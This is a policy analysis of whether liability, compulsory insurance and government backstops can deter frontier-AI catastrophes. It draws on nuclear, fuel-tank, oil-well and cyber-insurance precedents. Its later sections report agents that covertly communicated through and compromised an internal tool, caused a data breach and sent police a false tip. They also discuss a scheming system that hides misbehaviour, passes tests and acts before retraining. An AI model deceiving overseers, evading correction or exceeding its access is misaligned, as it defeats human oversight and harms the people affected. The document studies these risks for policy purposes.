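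It would be hard to find $200 billion of insurance, since private insurers could probably cover only the low tens of billions. With a $50 billion cap, the developer in the example would have no more reason to take the precaution than if it had no insurance, though its victims would be more likely to get paid. And a $200 billion cap could reduce what the richest companies owe. Trout and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of up to $1 trillion. Its value could collapse after a disaster, so it might not have $1 trillion to pay victims, but it might well have more than $200 billion.

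Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful. He thinks it would mostly make them develop less AI, and he wants to keep premiums affordable because AI may bring large benefits. But in Steven Shavell's analysis, one of the main attractions of strict liability is its effect on how much companies do. If some training runs are too dangerous to be worth doing even with every precaution, fewer training runs would be an improvement.

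### Making rivals pay

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Lawfare, 2025), Ben Gil Friedman proposes that if one frontier developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay all the damages, the others should pay the rest. Friedman takes the idea from state insurance guaranty associations, through which surviving insurers help pay a failed insurer's customers. The proposal resembles the way reactor owners share payments, except that riskier developers would pay more.

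Suppose a developer causes $60 billion in damage and can pay $20 billion before it goes bankrupt, and four other developers have to cover the remaining $40 billion. If a formula assigns 40 percent of that to the riskiest of the four, that company owes $16 billion. If it thinks there is a 1 percent chance per year that one of its rivals will cause such a disaster, its expected cost is $160 million a year, which gives it good reason to worry about them.

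Friedman expects developers to respond by monitoring one another. They might agree on safety practices and outside audits, or share tools for detecting dangerous behavior in a model. At present, a developer that gives such a tool to a competitor bears the cost and gets little in return. Developers might also insure one another, as many of the largest American law firms do. Friedman suggests that Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law.

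An antitrust exemption would also give established developers an excuse to set standards that a new competitor could not meet. Monitoring might be difficult in any case, because rivals would need access to models and internal tests that developers keep secret. $160 million a year may also be a small price for a company that expects to make far more by releasing its next model first.

The formula for dividing the bill is another weak point. Friedman suggests basing it on computing power, the number of parameters in a developer's models and revenue from AI. These mostly measure size, so a careful company and a reckless one of the same size would owe the same share, and becoming safer would not reduce it. Regulators could add the results of safety audits to the formula, but then someone would have to judge how safe each developer was.

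Sharing the bill could also make developers less careful. Friedman's simplest answer is that rivals should pay nothing until the developer at fault has run out of money. But he worries about bankrupting a company that might be close to a breakthrough in AI safety, or whose staff and technology a less scrupulous competitor might buy. Rivals could instead pay only the damages above a fixed amount and treat the money as a loan. Friedman also recognizes that his plan depends on the rest of liability law, because rivals owe nothing if victims cannot prove that the developer at fault is liable.

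### The nuclear industry's own insurer and inspectors

The nuclear industry provides some evidence that companies can police one another. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began requiring reactor owners to insure against the cost of stabilizing and cleaning up their own sites after an accident. They now need at least $1.06 billion of this cover per site. The only provider is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its customers.

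NEIL's members also have to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and spreads good practices among them. Trout cites research that found INPO very effective. In one case, managers ignored INPO's warnings about their plant, so INPO took the unusual step of sharing the warnings with the utility's board and the NRC. The utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

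Trout, Kvist and Dattani followed this example in 2026 when they proposed an insurer owned jointly by frontier developers. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout and colleagues add that such an insurer could pay for safety research that no single developer wants to fund alone. They also think developers already share a kind of liability, because an AI accident comparable to Three Mile Island would damage the whole industry's reputation.

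It is unclear how much of INPO's success came from liability. NEIL insures owners against damage to their own property, not claims from the public. Trout also credits peer pressure, the industry's dependence on public trust and the constant threat of government action. INPO's warning probably carried more weight because the NRC received it too.

Nuclear utilities also had less to lose by cooperating. When INPO began its work, most were local monopolies, so a utility in Ohio would lose no customers by showing one in Georgia how it maintained its pumps. Frontier developers compete for the same customers and often regard their methods as trade secrets. A mutual's inspectors would have to be independent of its members, which is harder to arrange when there are only a few members.

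### The government as insurer of last resort

Governments can cover losses that would bankrupt a whole industry. After September 11, a federal program helped bring private insurers back into the terrorism market. Trout and colleagues call this program a straight subsidy and say there is evidence that it led to moral hazard. They prefer the Price-Anderson approach, in which private companies pay first. They say the government could demand premiums, better security and more openness from AI developers in return for covering the largest losses.

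Price-Anderson is a poor guide to setting those premiums. When the government still insured large reactors, it charged each plant a fee based on its maximum power output. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that such a fee could have encouraged owners to build smaller plants, but not to make a plant of a given size safer.

Trout proposes charging developers a risk-based fee for each large training run, much like the tax Shavell considered. Officials would have trouble estimating the risk themselves, so Trout would have them regularly survey independent experts and the developers.

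The survey would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. For example, if the experts predict that 20 percent of the group will put the chance of a particular disaster at one in 1,000 or higher, but 35 percent do, the people who gave that answer score higher. In theory, an expert who expects most of the others to answer honestly will score best by answering honestly too.

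Developers would still want to understate the risk to lower their fees. The government could ignore a company's answers when calculating that company's fee, but the company could then exaggerate the risk to make its competitors pay more. Trout would therefore have independent experts greatly outnumber developers in the survey. His sample question covers any model trained with a given amount of computing power, so unless the survey also asked about individual developers, an unusually careful developer might pay as much as a careless one, as with the nuclear fees.

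Trout would spend some of the money on safety research, using a formula that favors projects with many backers. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, the government could add $12 million, but it would add nothing to a single developer's gift of $4 million. This would give developers a reason to fund research they all needed.

Because developers would pay the fee in advance, it could still discourage them from risking a disaster too large for even the government to cover. But the promise of compensation would be worthless if AI killed everyone.

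### How far the comparison holds

Critics call the Price-Anderson cap a subsidy because reactor owners do not have to insure against the full damage of the worst accidents. The economist Anthony Heyes agrees in the policy magazine Regulation (2002), but says nobody really knows how large the subsidy is. One study estimated it at up to $33 million per reactor per year. Heyes helped write a correction that cut the estimate to about a tenth of that, but he considers both figures unreliable because they assume that insurers know the true odds of a disaster.

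The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* estimates that the liability cap subsidizes each reactor by only about $600,000 a year, or less than 1 percent of the cost of new nuclear power. Its arithmetic is hard to follow, because it assumes a $500 billion accident three times in every 100 million years, which works out to $15,000 a year. Economists would have even less evidence for estimating the value of a liability cap for AI.

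The nuclear industry also has a licensing agency, the NRC, which regulates reactors from the choice of a site to the final shutdown (Balch & Bingham, *NRC Proposes Changes to Reactor Licensing Regs*, 2026). Heyes argues that because the liability cap means owners would pay for so little of a major disaster, it is left to the NRC to stop them from skimping on safety. A law that capped AI developers' liability without creating a regulator would copy the weaker incentive without the agency meant to make up for it. Trout does not propose this, and says his plan cannot fully substitute for regulation.

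Reactor owners also have reason to prevent a meltdown because it would destroy their own plant. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, almost 14 times what insurers spent on the public's claims. An AI developer might not suffer comparable damage. If terrorists used its model to design a virus, its offices and data centers would be unharmed, and it would mainly lose its reputation and some customers.

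The cost of a nuclear accident is also easier to estimate. A reactor stays in one place, so engineers can work out how many people live nearby and how far radiation might spread. American reactors also had almost 4,000 years of combined operating experience by the end of 2025. Even so, estimates of the damage from the 2011 Fukushima disaster range from more than $90 billion to more than $200 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar accident involving three American reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion, because each reactor's release would trigger a separate round of payments. That cap is below even the lowest damage estimate, and legislators would find it much harder to choose one for an AI system that nobody has built yet.

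A shared fund for AI would have far fewer contributors than the nuclear industry's. Five developers could match the nuclear fund's $15 billion by paying $3 billion each, which the largest could afford. To raise $200 billion, they would have to pay $40 billion each, probably just after a disaster had driven down the value of every AI company.

AI also changes much faster than nuclear power. The NRC adjusts the limit on reactor owners' shared payments every five years to account for inflation, and Congress recently extended the Price-Anderson system to 2065. A definition of a critical AI event that fits the models of 2027 could be out of date by 2029. Trout wants his government insurance program to have an expiration date, so that lawmakers have to revise it.

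## Does insurance make the insured more careful?

Insurance can make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for part of the harm. It can also make the company more careful, if the insurer charges less to customers who take precautions. Proposals for compulsory AI insurance need the second effect to outweigh the first. Some evidence suggests that it has for gas stations and oil drillers, but insurers have had more trouble achieving this in cybersecurity.

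### How premiums change behavior

Suppose a gas station's fuel tank has a 4 percent chance of leaking each year, and a leak costs $125,000 to clean up. Better equipment would cost $1,500 a year and cut the chance to 2 percent. It would save an average of $2,500 a year in cleanup costs, so the station ought to have it. Whether the owner buys it depends on who pays for leaks.

| Who pays for a leak | What the equipment saves the owner per year | Does the owner buy it? |
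|---|---|---|
| An uninsured owner who can afford the cleanup | $2,500 | Yes |
| An uninsured owner with only $30,000 | $600 | No |
| An insurer that charges every station the same | Nothing | No |
| An insurer that bases premiums on risk | $2,500 in lower premiums | Yes |

An owner who pays the same premium with or without leak-prevention equipment has no financial reason to install it. This problem is called moral hazard. A deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays, helps a little. With a $10,000 deductible, the equipment would save the owner $200 a year. Insurers can also inspect the station, refuse to cover it until the owner replaces the tank, or refuse to pay if the owner broke the terms of the policy.

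Even when premiums track risk, an insured owner has no more reason to take care than a rich, uninsured one. Trout (2026) therefore argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that insurance can reduce harm only where companies would otherwise take too little care. This may happen because they can't pay for the damage, or because the precaution mostly benefits someone else. Trout's example is a fire-resistant house, which also protects the houses next door. An insurer that covers the whole neighborhood profits from that added protection, while the homeowner doesn't.

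### Why the law might have to require insurance

The owner with only $30,000 has no financial reason to buy full insurance, which would cost $5,000 a year at a fair price. Going without costs this owner an average of $1,200 a year (a 4 percent chance of losing $30,000). A $50,000 policy would not help either, because the owner would still owe $75,000 of a $125,000 cleanup and lose everything. The policy would have to pay more than $95,000 to protect any of the owner's money.

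If the law requires full insurance, the owner would pay $5,000 a year with the old equipment or $4,000 with the new, including the cost of the equipment, and so has a reason to buy the new equipment. Some stations would close because they could not afford even $4,000, but that may be a good result if they were profitable only because other people would have paid for their leaks.

Trout notes that low assets do make precautions slightly cheaper. An owner who spends $1,500 on the equipment and still has a leak would have lost that money in bankruptcy anyway. At a 2 percent chance of a leak, this lowers the equipment's expected cost by only $30, and for a one-in-a-million catastrophe the reduction is almost nothing.

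Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, explain why insurance may work on small firms when other methods do not. Fines after an accident fail because the firm can declare bankruptcy, and safety rules fail because regulators cannot afford to monitor every firm. An insurer collects its premium before any accident and has its own money at stake.

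Compulsory insurance still depends on liability law. If victims cannot sue, the insurer expects no claims, so it has no reason to charge a dangerous company more. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) made a similar point to a California working group whose draft report suggested that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs of their actions.

Instead of requiring insurance, legislators could require companies to hold enough assets to pay for the harm they might do. According to Trout, economic theory does not clearly favor either method. Asset requirements may work better when a company mainly controls the chance of an accident, and insurance when the company mainly controls how bad the accident is.

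### Fuel tanks in Michigan

In 1988 federal regulators issued rules requiring owners of underground fuel tanks to carry at least $1 million of coverage for each leak. Gas stations complained that private insurance was scarce and expensive, so many states set up funds to pay for cleanups, mostly out of gasoline taxes. Owners paid the same small fee no matter how likely their tanks were to leak.

Michigan's fund ran out of money, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance, while Illinois and Indiana kept their funds. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared the three states over 14 years. The table covers only stations that stayed open throughout.

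| | Leaks per 100 stations per year, 1990–1994 | Leaks per 100 stations per year, 1996–2003 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 8.08 | 3.51 | 4.57 |
| Illinois | 6.27 | 3.72 | 2.55 |
| Indiana | 6.04 | 3.84 | 2.20 |

Leaks fell in all three states, partly because federal rules were phasing out the worst tanks. But they fell more in Michigan, and Yin and colleagues estimate that the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

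The Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents* gives examples of the premiums. One large insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A double wall added at most $3,000 to the price of a replacement tank and could save the owner about $5,300 in premiums over 30 years. About half of Michigan's advantage over Illinois came from fewer leaks at stations that stayed open. The rest came from the closure of Michigan stations that had been especially prone to leaks.

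Michigan started with older tanks, so it had more room to improve. Owners with private insurance might also have hidden more leaks, though Yin and colleagues doubt it, because inspectors would probably have found them and the fine was $11,000 a day. The study compares private insurance with a subsidized state fund, which is a more important limitation for AI. It is good evidence that risk-based premiums make insured companies more careful, but not that insured companies are more careful than uninsured ones.

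### Oil wells in Texas

The Texas oil industry provides a more direct test. Drillers are supposed to plug their wells when they stop using them, but a small driller can go bankrupt first and leave an "orphan" well for the state to deal with. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every driller to have a bond, usually an insurer's guarantee to cover the costs of dealing with a well if the driller does not. The requirement took effect for each driller when it renewed its annual license, between March 2002 and February 2003.

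Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to measure what happened. According to the paper's online appendix, 28 percent of the smallest fifth of drillers left the industry that year, up from about 17 percent the year before. Among the largest fifth, the rate stayed at about 7 percent.

The number of wells orphaned by departing drillers fell from about 16 a month to about 3. Violations of water protection rules fell by about a quarter. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes from a well uncontrolled, fell by 69 percent relative to the number of active drilling rigs. Boomhower estimated a 51 percent fall in blowouts when he used Louisiana as a comparison to account for any industry-wide changes.

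*Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) found that small drillers accounted for the fall in violations, while large drillers showed no meaningful change. The theory of judgment-proof firms predicts this difference, since large drillers could already pay for the damage they did.

Only part of the improvement came from greater care. Some small drillers reduced production, and those with the worst environmental records left, so much of the work moved to larger and safer companies. A bond also creates less moral hazard than an ordinary insurance policy, because the insurer can usually demand its money back from the driller. The study therefore supports making companies guarantee they can pay, but it is weaker evidence of how a fully insured company behaves.

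### How companies escape the requirement

The bonds did not permanently solve the problem. Texas had a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells in 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026). One likely reason is that bonds are often too small. Ho found in *Managing Environmental Liability* that bonds in 11 of 13 states were not enough to cover the average cost of plugging an orphan well.

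The amount is also open to political pressure. In June 2026 the Interior Department announced that it would cut the bond for drilling on federal land from $500,000 to $25,000 to encourage energy exploration (Energy Connects, *Trump Administration to Slash Oil-Drilling Bond Amount by 95%*). AI developers would have the same reason to lobby for a low insurance requirement, and could likewise argue that it would encourage investment.

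Companies can also avoid liability by passing dangerous assets to someone poorer. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that oil and gas companies often sell their low-revenue wells to companies with less revenue. The wells still produce about as much as similar wells, but the new owners are less likely to plug them.

Economists noticed this kind of behavior long before the Texas law. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied hazards that cause disease many years after exposure. A manufacturer could hand work that exposed people to a toxic chemical to a small separate company. By the time those people became ill, the company might have few assets or no longer exist. Ringleb and Wiggins linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how many small corporations entered risky industries.

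The pattern does not appear everywhere. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compared pollution under different states' hazardous waste laws and found that strict liability made accidental releases less frequent and less severe. Small firms may have specialized in riskier processes, but their number did not necessarily grow.

A large AI developer could similarly let a small company run its most dangerous agents. A law that required insurance only from the richest developers would encourage this, unless the developer stayed liable for what the agents did.

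### Are insurers good regulators?

Law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue in a piece for the Cato Institute that insurers can sometimes regulate conduct better than the government, because they have better information and compete with one another. An insurer that handles thousands of claims can learn which precautions work. If its customers then have fewer accidents, it can lower its premiums and attract more customers.

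In medicine, for example, the Closed Claims Project pooled records of malpractice claims and used them to develop best practices. Trout and colleagues credit it with helping to reduce deaths sharply while making insurance easier to get. In his 2026 article, Trout also points to American workplaces, where injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after the law had made employers responsible for injuries and insurers had sent in inspectors and safety engineers. But other things also changed over those two decades, including the machines, and may explain part of the decline.

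Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two law professors whose criticisms Trout tries to answer, think such successes are unusual. Competition can make insurers less demanding, because a customer who dislikes an expensive safety requirement can go to another insurer. Insurers sometimes charge too little to gain customers, or accept paperwork as proof of safety. Abraham and Schwarcz also argue that most of what insurers do to prevent losses only limits the carelessness that insurance itself causes.

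They could accept the Michigan results without changing their minds, since private insurance there replaced another kind of insurance. The Texas results are harder for them to explain, because many small drillers had no comparable guarantee before. But the Texas results depended largely on the law requiring the bonds, and few people expect insurers to make judgment-proof companies safer without such a requirement.

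### What cyber insurers learned

AI is more like computer security than fuel tanks, because the technology and its dangers both change quickly. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that insurers spent more than two decades trying to understand cyber risk but did little to reduce it.

Insurers had too few records of cyberattacks to learn from. State laws made companies report stolen personal data, so early policies mostly covered that. Companies kept other attacks secret to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. The records insurers did collect soon became outdated. Insurers failed to predict a surge in ransomware, in which hackers lock a victim's files and demand payment. They doubled or tripled many customers' premiums in response to the claims of 2019 and 2020.

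Cyber insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. Most relied on long questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication (requiring more than a password to log in) even if it had set it up badly. Insurers mostly set premiums by a company's industry and revenue, so better security earned little or no discount. Insurers that inspected customers more thoroughly risked losing them to competitors.

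Insurers could not always tell which precautions worked, even from claims. The lawyers they hired to manage the investigation of an attack sometimes kept the findings out of written records, because a victim could use them in court. This reduced what a company might have to pay for the attack but made future attacks harder to prevent. In medicine, by contrast, insurers' claims records helped doctors learn what had gone wrong.

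Trout accepts much of this history but thinks cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some basic requirements, including multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also says insurers' worries helped make such measures standard. Schwarcz and Wolff reply that insurers often lack good evidence about which measures work best.

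Trout adds that cyber insurance is now profitable. This shows that insurers can charge enough overall to cover their costs, but not that their customers suffer fewer attacks. If attacks and premiums both doubled, insurers could earn as much as before.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder for insurers in some ways. Insurers' records would miss attacks where nobody discovers that AI was involved. Few insurers employ people who can judge whether a model is safe, and experts disagree about which safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff are more hopeful about self-driving cars, because crashes are visible and frequent enough to provide useful records.

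AI also has an advantage because, as Trout points out, testers can cheaply attack a live system to see how it fails, which nobody would do to a nuclear reactor. He and his critics agree that insurers need laws requiring companies to disclose incidents.

### Does frontier AI meet Trout's conditions?

In his December 2025 paper, Trout tries to determine when insurance does more good than harm. He first asks whether companies have incentives to take too little care, and whether an insurer could correct those incentives. He then asks whether insurers are likely to succeed. The table applies his main conditions to frontier AI.

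| Condition | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|
| Companies could not pay for the worst harm they might do | Yes |
| Accidents are rare and very large, and hurt people who are not customers | Yes for a runaway agent, no for most chatbot mistakes |
| Companies share the benefits of safety research and a good reputation | Yes |
| Managers underestimate rare disasters | Probably |
| Insurers can measure how careful each company is | Partly |
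| Liability does not depend on proving fault | Mostly no |
| A specialist insurer covers all the main developers | No |
| Companies cannot simply insure themselves | No |

Customers can punish a careless company by switching to a competitor, as a business would if its AI coding agent kept deleting files. If a runaway agent empties a stranger's bank account, the stranger has no such option, so an insurer has more room to make the company careful. Trout would therefore limit compulsory insurance to catastrophes, which he defines as rare, sudden accidents costing more than $100 million.

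Even developers that can pay for an accident have reasons to neglect safety. Each would like its competitors to pay for the research and precautions that protect the whole industry. Trout thinks the company most willing to race ahead probably underestimates the danger the most.

It is more doubtful whether insurers could do anything about these problems. As long as liability depends on negligence, insurers may find it cheaper to pay for good lawyers than to make customers safer. Trout thinks strict liability would reduce that temptation, because hiding evidence of carelessness would no longer defeat a claim.

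A single specialist insurer would not risk losing customers to a more lenient one, though it could abuse its position. As in his 2026 proposal, Trout would prefer an insurer that the developers own jointly. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because a captive is not independent enough to tell its parent to stop a dangerous project. Google and Microsoft already use such subsidiaries.

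Trout uses the nuclear industry again to show that insurers can price rare disasters. In the 1970s, insurers estimated that a serious incident would occur about once every 400 years of reactor operation. The latest government report at the time estimated once every 20,000 years. Trout says the insurers' figure proved roughly right. But it was an estimate for reactors in general, and an AI insurer would also have to judge which developers were more dangerous.

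Trout argues that insurance could help even without that ability. If premiums rose with the number of people using a model, for example, developers would have to pay something in advance for the risk of a disaster, and might expand more slowly. But such premiums would not reward safety work, which is also the weakness of Friedman's formula for dividing damages among rivals.

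## Can liability deter a catastrophe that leaves no one to sue?

Insurers base premiums on the claims they expect to pay, but human extinction would leave nobody to file a claim, no court to hear it and no developer to pay damages.

Liability can fail to deter even disasters well short of extinction, because a company's loss stops at bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in property damage. The other has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion in damage but brings in more profit. Under strict liability, the developer would lose everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release. Even a company that could pay might not owe the full amount. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because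 they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair.

Negligence liability partly solves this problem, as it does for any judgment-proof firm. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer worth $5 billion could cause $200 billion in harm and can choose among three safety programs. The costs and probabilities in the table are his, and the other figures are calculated from them.

| Safety program | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Developer's total expected cost if liable | Developer's cost if not liable |
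|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million | $10 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million | $200 million |

The comprehensive program is best for society, but under strict liability the developer would choose the basic one. Under a negligence rule, if courts treated the advanced program as reasonable care, the developer would adopt it, because spending $50 million and owing nothing is cheaper than an expected cost of $60 million. If courts instead required the comprehensive program, the developer would choose the basic one and risk bankruptcy. After extinction, there would be no jury to decide whether the developer had been careful, so negligence has no advantage over strict liability for that outcome.

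Other possible causes of human extinction raise the same problem. The American judge Richard Posner wrote about several, including AI, in *Catastrophe* (2004). He relied on cost-benefit analysis, which a government can do before a disaster, but a court has to wait until someone sues. *Mises Daily* (2006), a libertarian publication, complained that each of Posner's proposals would give the state more power. People who share that worry have reason to hope that liability can deter a catastrophe instead, but it could do so only through smaller events that come first.

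### How likely does a warning accident have to be?

Robin Hanson and Gabriel Weil would charge developers extra for smaller accidents that could have ended much worse. Whether this works depends on how likely those accidents are.

If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, the expected cost is $10 billion, so the developer should expect to pay that much. If the model also has a 20 percent chance of causing a smaller, related accident first, a $50 billion award for that accident would make the developer's expected payment $10 billion. If the chance of the smaller accident is only 0.1 percent, the award would have to be $10 trillion, which no one can pay. The table assumes that the developer and its insurers can pay up to $100 billion.

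| Chance of a smaller accident | Award needed | Expected payment | Share of the $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $20 billion | $10 billion | 100% |
| 20% | $50 billion | $10 billion | 100% |
| 10% | $100 billion | $10 billion | 100% |
| 1% | $1 trillion | $1 billion | 10% |
| 0.1% | $10 trillion | $100 million | 1% |

Let *p* be the chance of the catastrophe, *L* the loss it would cause, *q* the chance of a smaller accident beforehand, and *A* the most the developer and its insurers can pay. The award for the smaller accident has to be *pL*/*q*, and the victims can collect all of it only if *q*/*p* is at least *L*/*A*. In this example, the catastrophe would cost 100 times what anyone could collect, so the smaller accident has to be at least 100 times as likely as the catastrophe.

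Extinction makes the condition much harder to meet. If the loss is $80 quadrillion, as in Weil's example, the smaller accident has to be 800,000 times as likely as extinction. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would need an 80 percent chance of causing a smaller accident first. If the chance of extinction were one in 100,000, the expected cost would be $800 billion, and the $100 billion available would be too little even if a smaller accident were certain. A government guarantee could raise the amount available for lesser disasters, but as Trout points out, governments are judgment-proof against extinction too.

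An award that is too small can still deter. A developer with a 50 percent chance of losing its whole business in a lawsuit would probably not release the model. But it would have little reason to make a dangerous model somewhat safer. If the correct award were $1 trillion, halving the risk of catastrophe would reduce it to $500 billion, and either amount would bankrupt the developer.

### Would there be a warning?

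Catastrophes differ in how much warning they give. Asteroids come in all sizes. Posner (2008) describes one only about 200 feet across that exploded over Siberia in 1908 with the force of a hydrogen bomb, and that might have killed millions of people if it had exploded over a major city. He also lists particle accelerators among possible threats to humanity, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Cost-benefit has its limits* (2005). If an experiment set off a reaction capable of consuming the planet, there would probably be no smaller version of that reaction that destroyed only the laboratory.

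There are several reasons to expect warnings before an AI catastrophe. Hanson's *Foom Liability* argues that so many steps would have to go wrong to cause one. Weil told AXRP that some systems might not mind being caught, such as one that cares only about finishing a clinical trial. Others might try to take over and fail.

Drawing on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's work, Weil argues that even a patient system might have a reason to act early. If it waits, its developer may retrain it and change its goals, so it might act before it is sure of succeeding. Weil adds that if one system gives no warning, a slightly different version might. A developer that cannot tell which version it has built still has to worry about being sued.

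The main counterargument is that a capable system that wanted power might behave well until it could succeed in taking it. If it knew that developers retrain or shut down models that misbehave, it would have good reason to pass every test and serve its customers honestly. Until it acted, it would look just like a safe system. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil for AXRP, worried that the most capable systems would either be fine or do something terrible and get away with it. Retraining might even make warnings rarer, because developers can correct only the bad behavior they notice, and a system could become better at hiding its bad behavior.

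The incidents of 2026 are evidence that some failures give warnings. OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot", and its technical report describes earlier signs. In May, agents unexpectedly used one of OpenAI's internal software tools to communicate with one another, and in early July they compromised the same tool and caused an outage. But these earlier events happened inside OpenAI and gave no outsider a reason to sue, so the company would have owed nothing under either Hanson's formula or Weil's before the breach.

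The breach is much weaker evidence about deceptive systems, because the agents were, according to OpenAI, only trying to solve a test. A system with a long-term plan would have had good reason not to reveal its abilities for the sake of a test score. As far as anyone knows, Anthropic's agent, which sent the police a false tip about a murder, was not hiding a plan either.

Ramakrishnan notes that researchers have already seen frontier models deceive people in some test environments, which is a reason to expect that people will detect at least some deceptive systems. But researchers can count only the deceptions they catch, so these tests provide little evidence about how often a more capable system would escape notice.

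The difference affects which precautions developers would take. Suppose half of the $10 billion risk comes from reckless failures, with a 20 percent chance of a smaller accident first, and half from deceptive systems, with a 0.1 percent chance. If the award for each kind of accident covers only its own half of the risk, the award for a reckless failure is $25 billion, and the developer expects to pay the full $5 billion. The award for a deceptive one is $5 trillion, so a developer that can pay only $100 billion expects to pay $100 million for that half. Halving the deceptive risk would save the developer at most $50 million, though it would be worth $2.5 billion to everyone else.

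Under Weil's original formula, damages could also cover the deceptive risk whenever a reckless failure reached court, which would raise that award to about $50 billion. But the jury would have to estimate a danger that the accident had revealed almost nothing about. Trout doubts that punitive damages for related accidents would make developers much more careful, because such awards send a "very oblique and noisy signal" about what to fix. In his later paper on insurance, he expects efforts against smaller catastrophes to reduce the risk of extinction only to the extent that the two risks are correlated.

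Weil (2024) accepts in *The limits of liability* that his method would not work for disasters that are unlikely to give a warning. So far, there is reasonable evidence that AI systems that cheat on tests or ignore restrictions will cause small accidents before large ones, but very little evidence that a system deliberately waiting for a chance to act would.

### Developers who think the risk is negligible

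Some developers do not believe that AI could kill everyone. In 2024, Weil gave the example of Meta, whose chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, dismissed the idea. Weil's insurance requirement is aimed at such companies.

Liability could influence developers even if they remain unconvinced that AI could cause extinction, because they would pay according to the jury's estimate of the risk rather than their own. A company might think a catastrophe impossible but accept that its agents could break into an electricity company's computers, and that a jury would award billions of dollars in damages. An insurer would also need to predict both the accident and the verdict.

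This fails if the company and its insurer both think even the smaller accident is very unlikely. An insurer also can't lose more than the policy's limit, so one that has sold $10 billion of cover has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $20 billion or $20 trillion.

A system might also look safe on all the available evidence and then kill everyone. Weil told AXRP that no policy short of an outright ban on building such systems would prevent this. People who think this scenario is likely will see it as an argument for a ban. Weil doubts that a ban is politically possible in the United States and expects that enforcing one worldwide would be extraordinarily difficult.

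### Slow courts

The best-known chatbot lawsuit ended in a settlement almost two years after the death it concerned. Frontier developers released several generations of models in that time. A suit over a near-catastrophe would probably be more complicated, and the developer might build a far more dangerous system before a court decided who was at fault.

Expected damages can still influence developers before any court rules, but delay weakens this effect. For a company that could earn 10 percent a year on its money, paying $50 billion five years from now is equivalent to paying about $31 billion today. A court could make up the difference by adding interest. Van der Merwe and colleagues think the prospect of a long lawsuit can itself make companies more careful.

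Waiting for a judgment can also make a company more reckless, and adding interest to the judgment does not fix this. Ramakrishnan calls this a "gamble for resurrection". Suppose a developer worth $20 billion expects to lose a $60 billion lawsuit in three years. Its shareholders will be left with nothing unless it earns more than $40 billion before then. Rushing out a risky new model might have a 10 percent chance of earning $200 billion, which would leave them with $160 billion after the judgment. If the model fails or hurts people, the shareholders are no worse off, because they would have lost everything anyway.

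Under a negligence rule, the developer might avoid acting recklessly, because a jury that saw it do so would be less likely to believe it had been careful before. Ramakrishnan thinks this helps but does not solve the problem. In some cases a court could freeze the developer's assets or supervise its spending, but only if it saw the danger in time.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) expects lawsuits to take years and end in fines too small to matter to AI companies, so it recommends making executives personally liable. Ramakrishnan suggests a narrower version, in which legislatures could make officers and directors pay for certain catastrophes if their company had not hired independent experts to look for that kind of danger. An executive worth $50 million cannot pay for a $50 billion disaster, but might fear losing a house and savings more than the company losing money. The law would also have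 to stop the company from covering the executive's loss.

### Racing rivals

Competition can make a developer take a risk even if it expects to pay for the full harm. Suppose two developers have equal chances of finishing a new model first, and the winner will earn $100 billion. Six months of extra safety work would cut a developer's expected damages from $10 billion to $5 billion. But if only one of them did the work, its chance of winning would fall from 50 percent to 30 percent, which would cut its expected earnings by $20 billion.

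| | Rival also waits | Rival does not wait |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | $45 billion | $25 billion |
| Developer does not wait | $60 billion | $40 billion |

The figures are each developer's expected winnings minus its expected damages. Each does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does, so both hurry and end up with $40 billion each instead of $45 billion. The damages correctly equal the expected harm in this example, but they don't deter hurrying because most of what a developer gains by it comes at its rival's expense. The law would have to charge an extra $20 billion for hurrying to make waiting worthwhile, although the extra harm is only $5 billion.

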